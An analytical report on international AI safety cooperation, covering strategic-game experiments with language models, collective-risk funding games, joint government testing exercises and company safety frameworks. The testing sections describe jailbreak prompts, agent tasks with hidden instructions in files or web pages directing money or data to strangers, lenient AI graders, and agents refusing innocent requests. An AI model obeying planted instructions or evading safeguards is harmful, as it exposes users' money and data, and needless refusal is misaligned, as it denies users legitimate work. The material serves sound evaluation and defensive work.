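In August 2026, a team that included both researchers published *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), in which seven language models played the same game and their choices were compared with those of the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The figure was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, while three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

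Players with similar averages could still play very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven recurring patterns, and the human players showed all eleven. Every Claude Opus 5 game that they sorted fell into one of two patterns, both of which began with Safe moves by both players. More than half of the sequences from GPT-5.4-nano, the model closest to the human average, fitted none of the patterns.

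The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, and the same was true of Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players, and those of two Gemini models depended more on the risk level. Neither the people nor the AI models closely matched the researchers' benchmark, a simplified strategic model that predicts Unsafe play about 99 percent of the time at the low risk level, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the high one.

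Instructions changed the models' behaviour far more than measured personality changed people's. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very unwilling, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the choice of gamble had practically no correlation with Unsafe play (−0.015).

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The results of simulating an international AI race with a single language model may reflect that model and its prompt more than how governments would behave.

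### When competitors trade ideas

None of these games let rivals exchange safety methods. In the closest experiments, competitors trade commercially useful ideas instead. Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung (2019) had students, mostly from a business school, play rival fund managers in *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information*. The players took turns, and each had a 50 or 90 percent chance of coming up with a new idea. A player who kept an idea gained a small advantage but ended the exchange, while sharing it gave the rival a chance to respond with another. Players' decisions to share depended more on whether they believed the rival was willing to share in return than on the rival's ability to produce ideas.

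In the same experiment, some players began with more ideas than their rivals. Ganglmair and Holcomb (2026) report in *When Goliath Shares with David* that the better-supplied player opened the exchange in 94.7 percent of cases in the comparison group but in only 64.4 percent when the gap was very large. The initial gap did not affect how long an exchange lasted once it had begun. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader too far ahead also refuses to share, but because it no longer fears its rival, whereas the leader in this experiment has more to give away in its first move.

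Ganglmair and Holcomb suggest that pilot projects and disclosure in stages would make the first step easier. AI safety institutes could, for example, exchange one harmless test before discussing sensitive ones. A laboratory may have a reason to share safety methods that the fund managers lacked for investment ideas, because it may benefit when its rival has fewer accidents. But it may also have to admit that its own model failed, which could make it less willing to share.

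The timing of disclosure also matters. Boudreau and Lakhani (2013), in *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results*, divided 733 people into matched groups to compare disclosure rules in a bioinformatics contest. When competitors disclosed their work only at the end, more people entered and they tried a wider range of approaches, according to *Open Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, a short summary of the experiment. They also put considerable effort into weaker approaches. Institutes that share unfinished tests might waste less effort but produce fewer independent ideas, which would be a loss while nobody knows which tests work best.

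### Filling a common fund

The best-known experiment on joint funding, published by Manfred Milinski and colleagues in 2008, is about climate change. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated part of the experiment, describes its design. Six players each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put nothing, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group had to collect €120 in total. If it succeeded, the players kept their remaining money, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it failed, they risked losing all the money they had left.

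A fair share was €20 per player. For each risk level, the table shows what players could expect to keep if everyone paid that share, what they could expect to keep if nobody paid anything, and the results from ten groups.

| Chance of losing the remaining money after failure | Kept if everyone pays a fair share | Expected amount kept if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
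| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Players had good reason not to pay when the risk of loss was 10 percent. The failures at 90 percent are more troubling, because half the groups missed the target even though meeting it would have left everyone far better off. If governments behave similarly, a joint fund to prevent an AI catastrophe will attract little money from those that think a catastrophe unlikely, and it may fall short even when its members fear one.

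Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, tested two changes to the game with 240 students in Germany. The risk of loss was 50 percent. A computer made the first three rounds of payments, so every group started with €36 in its fund. In half the groups, the computer took all this money from three players, leaving them with €28 each while the other three still had €40. In some groups, players could also announce twice how much they intended to pay, but these announcements were not binding.

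Without announcements, 5 of 10 equal groups and 2 of 10 unequal groups reached the target. With announcements, 7 equal groups and 6 unequal groups did. Players mostly kept their word. Richer players paid more from the start in the unequal groups that succeeded, averaging €3.17 in the first free round, compared with €2.06 in those that failed. With only ten groups of each kind, even the rise from 2 to 6 could be due to chance by the usual statistical standard.

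The equal groups without announcements did much better than the 2008 groups facing the same 50 percent risk, which succeeded once in ten attempts. The money already in the fund probably helped. After putting in their first €6, players could expect to keep €17 if nobody paid any more and €20 if everyone paid a fair share, so cooperation now had a small advantage. A founding donation that nobody can withdraw might help a real fund in the same way, as long as it brings the target closer instead of replacing what others would have paid.

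Communication can help even without promises. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020) ran a similar game with 351 students in southern China. Some groups could answer a few yes/no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to succeed. This raised the success rate from just over 50 percent to over 90 percent in groups of three, and from just over 30 to 60 percent in groups of seven. In groups of eleven, it rose only from about 10 to 20 percent, or roughly one more success among eight groups. The researchers found similar results in northern China and among volunteers from 33 nations. A fund that depends on three large contributors may therefore be easier to fill than one that needs money from all ten members of a network.

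Governments also answer to voters, and one experiment included voters. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) divided groups of 18 people into six "countries" of three. One person in each country decided how much of the members' combined money to pay, and the other two watched. In the first game, with a 90 percent risk of loss, 33 percent of these groups reached the target, compared with 60 percent of groups of six people playing for themselves. The researchers had picked the first representatives at random, so the difference came from acting for others or from chance. Representatives did pay significantly less than people playing for themselves.

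After that first game, the countries tended to re-elect representatives who had paid less and vote out those who had paid more. The groups still did better with practice, because representatives who had been paying a fair share began to pay extra to make up for the others. They covered the whole shortfall in 4 of 15 groups in the first game and in 10 of 15 by the third. A joint AI fund might likewise reach its target if a few governments pay what the others don't, but only if their own voters accept this for several rounds.

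In all these games, players knew the exact target. Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which free riding increased and groups failed more often when the target was uncertain. Nobody knows how much alignment research would be enough, so an open-ended research fund resembles the games with uncertain targets. A shared set of tests or a computing centre with a known price is closer to the games in which groups often succeeded.

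## Joint tests of AI models by government institutes

A shared set of tests is one of the simpler things governments can build together. Since 2024, members of the Network have jointly tested AI models three times and published the results. Their reports are probably the most detailed public record of countries sharing safety practices.

The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain became its coordinator in December 2025, when the members gave it its present name. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, treated the new name as part of a trend. Britain's institute had already become the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK government's *Efforts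 to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the members' wish to concentrate on the science of measuring AI. They had been doing this from the start, as all three exercises were about how to test models and none aimed to decide whether a model was safe to release.

Members also have different reasons for taking part. British ministers say they want the public to trust AI enough to adopt it. CAISI wants technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. Governments with different aims can still work on the same tests because agreeing on how to score a model doesn't commit any of them to a policy.

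### Three scores for one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model. They used three public tests, knowing that current models already scored near the top on at least two of them. This did not matter because the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) wanted to learn how institutes could test together, not to find anything new about the model.

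One test consisted of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. All three teams put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step. The American team measured an accuracy of 96.4 percent, the British team 94.8 percent and the Singaporean team 89.9 percent, although the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples.

The teams had recorded their settings as they went, so they could compare methods. They then exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and looked for faults in the code. The differences came from how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. A model that reasons step by step may need several paragraphs to reach an answer. If the limit stops it too early, or the software looks for the number in the wrong place, a correct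 solution counts as a mistake.

After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent, almost the same as the American score. The original set-up had lowered the model's score by about one mark in sixteen. The British score stayed slightly lower, possibly because the British team had used different examples.

A score of 89.9 percent looks plausible, so Singapore had little reason to suspect a fault until it saw the other results. It might also have caught the error alone by comparing its score with the developer's published one. But a confidential test of whether a model can help make a weapon may have no published score. Another institute's result may then be the only check against the same fault, which would make a dangerous model look less dangerous.

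The teams also disagreed on a reading-comprehension test, but this time nobody had made a mistake. The test includes questions whose answers are not in the accompanying text, to see whether a model will invent one. Its score, called F1, combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model gives.

| Institute | Examples in the prompt | Instructions | F1 score |
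|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The American team spent extra time improving its prompt, so its score is closer to the best the model can do, while the British score is closer to what a user would get from a simple request. The American score would be more useful to a government worried about misuse by skilled attackers, but a school choosing a reading assistant might prefer the British one. The teams concluded that evaluators should report a range of scores across different prompts and record how they got each one.

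The American team ran the last test, of general knowledge and reasoning, in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were in English for every language, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap. Members concluded that they needed native speakers, whom the Network could supply more easily than any one institute.

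### Ten languages and a lenient grader

The next exercise, published at the Paris summit in February 2025, used those native speakers mainly to test whether a model's safeguards hold when a user writes in another language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

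The institutes started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. They produced more than 6,000 new translations, using people and translation software, and had native speakers check them. Singapore's institute then tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), with the prompts. A third AI model graded the answers, and native speakers at the institutes graded them again. If the two grades differed, the human grade took precedence.

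On average, people found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. For at least one of the models, only about half the answers to jailbreaking prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

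The results for the AI grader are more useful to other evaluators, because many of them rely on such graders to save time. Its grades differed from human grades on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers, 15.0 percent of Telugu answers and 10.6 percent of Mandarin answers. The difference was above 5 percent in six of the ten languages. Most often, the grades differed because the AI grader passed an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user gave a man's name and address and asked about running a DNA test on a lock of his hair. The model explained what the test would need and suggested legal advice. The AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human grader rejected it because the details amounted to help.

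These percentages are not a reliable ranking of the languages. Different people graded different languages, so a high figure for Japanese could mean that the AI grader was poor at Japanese or that the Japanese reviewers were strict. Most languages had few reviewers, and the published results come from a single run in each language. Reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

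Local knowledge also exposed faults in the questions themselves. The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, found a prompt meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer would have been harmless, and even a perfect translation of the prompt would not test for infringement there.

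A smaller part of the exercise, led by Britain, tested Mistral Large on cybersecurity tasks. One set of 13,000 prompts came from an internal French benchmark, and the team ran each prompt ten times. This time, members agreed on their prompts beforehand and used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this made reviewing the results quicker than in the pilot. Members had changed their practice within about three months, a small but clear case of adoption.

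### Testing agents on fraud and data leaks

In July 2025, at a meeting in Vancouver, the Network published an exercise on AI agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a file reader or an e-mail program. Seah, Zheng and colleagues later published the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026).

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The tests included 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The AI agents used simulated tools, so a successful fraud harmed nobody. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. The remaining tasks were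 innocent but easy to get wrong, such as a request to post several messages, one of which contained a password.

Agent A passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average, ranging from about 33 to 57 percent depending on the language. Agent B averaged about 23 percent, with a range of about 14 to 35 percent. Both did worse than the models tested in conversation in the previous exercise, but the models and tasks were different, so Seah and colleagues treat the comparison only as a hint that agents are harder to make safe.

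An agent could fail a task without doing anything dangerous, either by refusing an innocent request or by being unable to get its tools to work. In English, about 30 percent of innocent tasks failed in one of these ways. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence. The French institute concluded that evaluators should report the three kinds of task separately, because a single overall figure is extremely hard to interpret.

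The combined figure can be misleading, as the Farsi results show. Both agents often began harmful tasks in Farsi but failed to finish them, although they finished similar tasks in English. The Canadian reviewers found that the agents were worse at using the translated tools and no more cautious. The reviewers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves. A government that took such failures as proof of good safeguards could underestimate the risk from the next model.

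The small number of tasks limits the conclusions that can be drawn about any single language. With 156 tasks, two percentage points correspond to about three tasks, and chance alone could move a score near 46 percent by about eight points in either direction. Each published score also came from one run. The results support the finding that both agents often failed, but not a ranking of languages with similar scores.

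The institutes used two AI graders this time and kept the graders' verdicts separate from the sheets that people filled in, so that people would not be influenced by them. They separated the two after feedback from the previous exercise, where not doing so may have made people and the AI grader seem to agree more than they did. One grader disagreed with people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The graders usually did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, the user told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI graders classed the request as innocent.

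AI graders were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin. An evaluator who relied only on AI graders would therefore tend to overestimate how safe an agent is.

### When a cybersecurity test measures the wrong thing

The other half of the agent exercise, led by Britain, tested how well two open models could find hidden text by breaking into simulated computer systems. The Cybench benchmark had 40 professional-level tasks, and the easier Intercode had 79. The British, Australian and EU teams repeated each task ten times and then varied one setting at a time.

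Some failures came from faults in the tests rather than the agent's lack of skill. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, both agents failed all ten times after the test environment could not reach an online file that the researchers could open in an ordinary browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40 percent of one agent's failed attempts and 13 percent of the other's. Seah and colleagues warn that a more capable agent could have solved some of these tasks another way, but the scores may still be too low.

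The teams also checked whether limits on tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) were holding the agents back. Model E used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens in about 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the allowance barely improved its score. The transcripts showed the agent repeating plans that had already failed. Evaluators who had looked only at how often it reached the limit might have attributed these failures to the test rather than to a weakness in the model.

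Across repeated attempts, Model F sometimes solved and sometimes failed 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model E did the same on 39. A single run may give a fair average over many tasks, but it is poor evidence about any one of them. Five attempts removed most of the uncertainty that repetition could remove, and another five added little, so an institute with a small budget could stop at five.

Testing models at the same temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, can favour one of them. Temperature had little effect on Model F, but Model E solved fewer tasks at high values, probably because the two models' other sampling settings differed. Evaluators may need a few trial runs to find out whether using the same temperature for every model is fair.

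Two of the most common errors in the joint exercises make a model seem less dangerous than it is. A broken test environment makes the model look less capable, and a lenient grader makes it look safer. Institutes have good reason to share such errors quickly, because a government testing alone would tend to underestimate the danger without noticing anything wrong.

### Who ran the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the three exercises and found that the members that led an exercise also ran its models and built the tools for analysing the results.

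| Exercise | Leaders | Others that ran tests | Other contributors | Role of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Singapore, UK, US | None recorded | Other members, unnamed | Joint leader |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Japan, Singapore, UK | Australia | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, US | Input on the cybersecurity analysis |
| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Australia, EU, France, South Korea | Canada, Japan, Kenya | Did not take part |

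The United States led the pilot but did not take part in the agent exercise, though it stayed in the Network. The exercise's cybersecurity team still used CAISI's version of Cybench, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting five months later.

Kenya's case casts more doubt on the idea that joint tests build skills everywhere. Its institute improved the tests for everyone. It judged and analysed answers in Kiswahili for the language exercise, and wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise. Singapore's institute replaced M-Pesa, a mobile payment service used in Kenya, with Airtel Money when it prepared the Hindi version.

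But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, and the grading followed Singapore's framework. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. If AI safety is partly a weakest-link problem, Kenya needs to be able to repeat such a test next year without Singapore's help, and the reports don't show that it can.

Kenya may have done more than the reports show, since they describe the leaders' work in more detail. Lack of money also doesn't fully explain the difference, because Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada running a model either. They recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and letting each lead part of an exercise. This would probably make the exercises slower and more expensive, but participants would learn more than they do from translating and grading.

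### From lessons to written guidance

By October 2026, the Network had published no joint exercise after the one on agents. Its members had turned instead to writing down what they agreed on, settling eight points at the San Diego meeting in December 2025 and publishing them in February 2026. Besides the points on methods and languages described earlier, they agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, check transcripts for faults and report how uncertain the results are. According to UK AISI, they also want headline findings that non-specialists can understand.

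The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released its first full guidance, *Best Practice*, at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who test models that others have built. Much of its advice matches problems that arose in the joint testing exercises.

| Problem in an exercise | Advice in the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| Singapore's software marked correct mathematics answers wrong | Start with small runs, keep full logs and read transcripts of failures |
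| Different prompts moved a reading score by more than nine points | Record every prompt tried, why it changed and what effect it had |
| AI graders accepted harmful answers | Compare the AI grader with human judgements on a representative sample |
| Many results came from a single run | Run several trials per question and report the uncertainty |

The guidance also makes recommendations that go beyond these lessons, such as splitting a test's questions into separate sets. Evaluators should use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, typically 70 to 80 percent to improve their prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent, unseen until then, for the final score. Otherwise they may find a prompt that happens to suit the final questions and mistake it for a better measurement of the model. This rule would have been useful in the pilot's reading test, where one team had worked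 much harder on its prompt than the others.

It is hard to tell how much of this advice depended on the joint exercises. Repeated trials and careful records are standard in many sciences, and the Network based its guidance partly on a draft that NIST had written for the United States. Without the exercises, evaluators would probably have received much of the same advice from NIST. The Network's main contribution may be that nine members besides the United States now endorse the advice, which makes their results easier to compare.

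The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of what a model can do, that somebody else has already designed. It leaves out:

- designing new tests and interpreting the results
- attacks on a model's safeguards
- tests of AI agents
- expert judgements of whether a model can do specialised work
- measurements of how a model tends to behave
- studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task
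- open-world evaluations, a new kind of test that researchers are still developing

These gaps matter because the language exercise was mainly about safeguards and the July 2025 exercise was entirely about agents. The guidance therefore covers the type of test used in the pilot but not the main subjects of the two larger exercises. Members note that much of their advice also applies to agents, and they refer readers to other guides for the rest. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agents will get particular attention in the next round.

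This gap is more pressing because agent tests can themselves cause security problems. OpenAI reports that in July 2026, UK AISI stopped a set of evaluations involving its models after security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. The institute contained the activity within about an hour. In another case that month, a faulty set-up at the testing company Irregular gave OpenAI's models access to the public internet during a cybersecurity exercise, although Irregular had told the models they had no such access. Advice on isolating an agent during a test would probably help evaluators more than further advice on multiple-choice questions.

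There is little public evidence so far that outside evaluators use the guidance. Canada's institute cites it and describes its own advice as consistent with it, but the institute is a member of the Network, so this is weak evidence of wider adoption. The Paris Call of November 2026 gives the Network a role, which may bring the guidance more readers. Stronger evidence would be a case in which a testing company changed its procedure because of the guidance and then found an error it would otherwise have missed.

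### What evaluators should tell each other

Members had not settled what evaluators should share and what they should keep secret. In 2026, Canada's institute proposed an answer in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post published by ISED, the Canadian industry ministry. The post recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for three audiences.

The public would learn a test's purpose, method and limitations, but not the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards. Trusted bodies, such as governments and other members of the Network, could receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers would receive the full details of a weakness so they could fix it. If a test contained instructions for making a weapon, evaluators would publish only how they built and checked the test, perhaps with harmless invented examples.

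Canada's institute also wants evaluators to disclose any ties to the developer and to report the uncertainty in their scores. In its example, a model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, its score could plausibly fall between 74 and 89 percent. Another model that scored 87 on the original test might therefore be no better.

Publishing even harmless test questions is a problem because developers may train new models on them, deliberately or by accident. A model that has seen the questions can score well without being any safer or more capable. The Canadian post therefore recommends keeping a large part of each test secret. But outsiders cannot fully repeat a test that is mostly secret, and repeatability is one of the principles that members agreed on in San Diego.

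The Network has faced this trade-off with its language exercise. Singapore's institute put the data online, so any country can use the translated prompts without paying for them again. But a good score on them becomes weaker evidence each year they stay public. Members could share a second, secret set only among themselves. This would preserve the test but exclude the poorer countries outside the Network that have the most to gain from free material.

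Canada's proposal is not binding, and other members have published posts on related questions. France's institute, for instance, advises evaluators with little money to work out first which decision a test could change, then start with a quick, cheap version of the test. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole AI product instead of only the model inside it.

### Whether a model became safer

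The three exercises show that institutes can find and correct each other's measurement errors. More accurate scores matter for safety if they lead a government or company to make better decisions. None of the published reports describes such a decision, or a developer changing a model because of what the institutes found.

The design of the exercises made such a result unlikely. Vij and colleagues offer their findings as feedback to developers, and a company could act on learning that its model gives a warning and then helps anyway. But they do not reveal which scores belong to which model, so the public cannot put pressure on the company with the weaker safeguards. The language exercise also used open-weight models that people had already downloaded, so developers could improve the next version but could not fix every copy in use.

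Tests in which an institute works directly with a company offer better evidence. OpenAI reports that CAISI found a way to get past its systems' security protections about half the time, and that the company fixed the weaknesses within one business day. This test clearly changed what a developer did, but it involved an American agency and an American company, and it was not part of the Network's exercises. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a test that the American and British institutes carried out together before the model's release. Joint testing before release can get a foreign institute's findings to the developer in time for it to act on them.

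The Network could look for a similar effect in its own work by giving the prompts from the language exercise to newer models from the same developers and checking whether the answers had improved. Even a large improvement would not show that the exercise had caused it, since companies strengthen safeguards for many reasons and the newer models may have been trained on the published prompts. The Network could also ask the developers whether anyone on their staff had used the findings.

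## What governments and companies have promised to disclose

There is no public record of a developer changing a model because of the Network's joint exercises, so researchers who want to know whether safety practices spread also look at what companies publish about themselves. Since 2024, governments have asked developers to sign commitments to disclose how they manage risk. Publishing the promised document is stronger evidence that safety practices are spreading than signing the commitment, which is only a promise. The strongest evidence is a company acting on the document, for example by holding back a model it would otherwise have released.

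### Twenty signatures and twelve frameworks

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models and the threshold at which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. The companies were to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

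By March 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

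The timing suggests that the promise had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit opened, so the commitments cannot explain those. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others first published theirs in early February 2025, just before the deadline. Some might have done so eventually anyway, but it is unlikely that they all independently chose the same fortnight.

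Companies that missed the deadline faced few consequences. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades nine developers, found that Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework two years after signing.

### What reviewers found in the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. The researchers also calculated what a company would score overall if it matched the highest score any of the twelve received on each criterion.

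| Part of risk management | Median company | Best practices of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Publishing a good practice evidently does not make competitors adopt it. If it did, the two columns would be close together. The gap is widest in governance, which should be the easiest part to copy. For instance, Anthropic described in detail a post similar to that of an executive risk officer. Such a post is not secret, yet the median score for having one was zero.

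The scores have limits. The criteria build on earlier work by SaferAI, which carried out the review, and a company may do more or less than its framework describes. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation.

Their complaint about vague wording is stronger. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and none scored above 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several measured the risk of a new model relative to competitors' models. If every developer accepted a model up to a tenth more dangerous than the most dangerous one already on the market, eight successive releases could more than double the danger without any company breaking its rule.

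Companies can also change their promises. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, including four between February and May 2026. Frequent revisions may mean that a company is learning, but without a record of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is instead weakening its commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a dangerous threshold.

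Some of these companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. This may be no worse than a promise to pause alone, since the same kind of condition sustains the safe pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the firms in that model know what counts as racing, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a joint pause without defining what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide.

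There is some evidence that companies show restraint in practice. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and the company judged it too dangerous to release without tight restrictions. The Seoul signatories promised to make this kind of decision, but that promise may not explain Anthropic's choice. The company had published its framework eight months before Seoul, and it might have restricted the model just to avoid blame for a wave of cyberattacks. In June it released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds, so a company and its government can evidently set different thresholds for release.

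### Why careful companies sign first

Companies that sign a commitment often behave better than those that don't, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Suppose ten of twenty companies are careful. Careful companies publish a framework 80 percent of the time and the others 20 percent of the time, whether or not they sign anything. If nine careful companies and three others sign, about 65 percent of the signatories will publish, compared with about 28 percent of the rest. The commitment would seem to have more than doubled the rate of publication, even though it had no effect.

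The nine developers in the 2026 index show how little a signature reveals by itself.

| Developer | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Signed the Paris Call | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | No | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | D- |
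| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Yes | F |

On the index's scale of 0 to 4.3, the seven Seoul signatories average 1.4 and the two other developers 0.7. The difference is partly circular, because signing at Seoul is one of the 37 indicators behind the grades. Both non-signatories are also Chinese and work under different rules. The signatories received both the highest and the lowest grades, and Mistral, which scored lowest, later signed the Paris Call.

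Comparing each company with its own earlier conduct would be a better test, but new laws complicate the comparison. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments when they appeared and said that governments would need to back them with formal regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. California has since required large frontier developers to publish frameworks, and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice must supply theirs to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as the deadlines for these requirements approached, so the improvement is probably due more to the law than to the Seoul commitments. Companies may also write looser frameworks if they can be fined for violating them.

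### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large democratic economies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through talks known as the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework based on that code. Participants describe in their own words how they identify and manage risks, protect their systems, report what their models can and cannot do, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. They also describe their safety research and their work for the public benefit.

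Twenty organisations took part in the first round in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as Japanese telecommunications companies that mostly use AI in their own services. The framework therefore reaches companies that would not write their own framework for catastrophic risk. Because everyone answers the same questions, a newcomer can look up how twenty others handle an incident and copy the best routine.

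The OECD publishes companies' answers without verifying them, so a company that only describes its practices well can look much like one that has good practices. Political support also seems to have faded. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an update to the framework came out in May 2026 alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. But the texts that G7 leaders adopted the following month did not mention the process.

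### Warnings between competitors

A public questionnaire is the wrong place to describe a fresh way of breaking through a model's safeguards. For that, companies have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In 2025 it announced an agreement among its member firms to share three kinds of information:

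- flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security
- threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale

The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It presumably would not cover a chatbot that gives poor medical advice.

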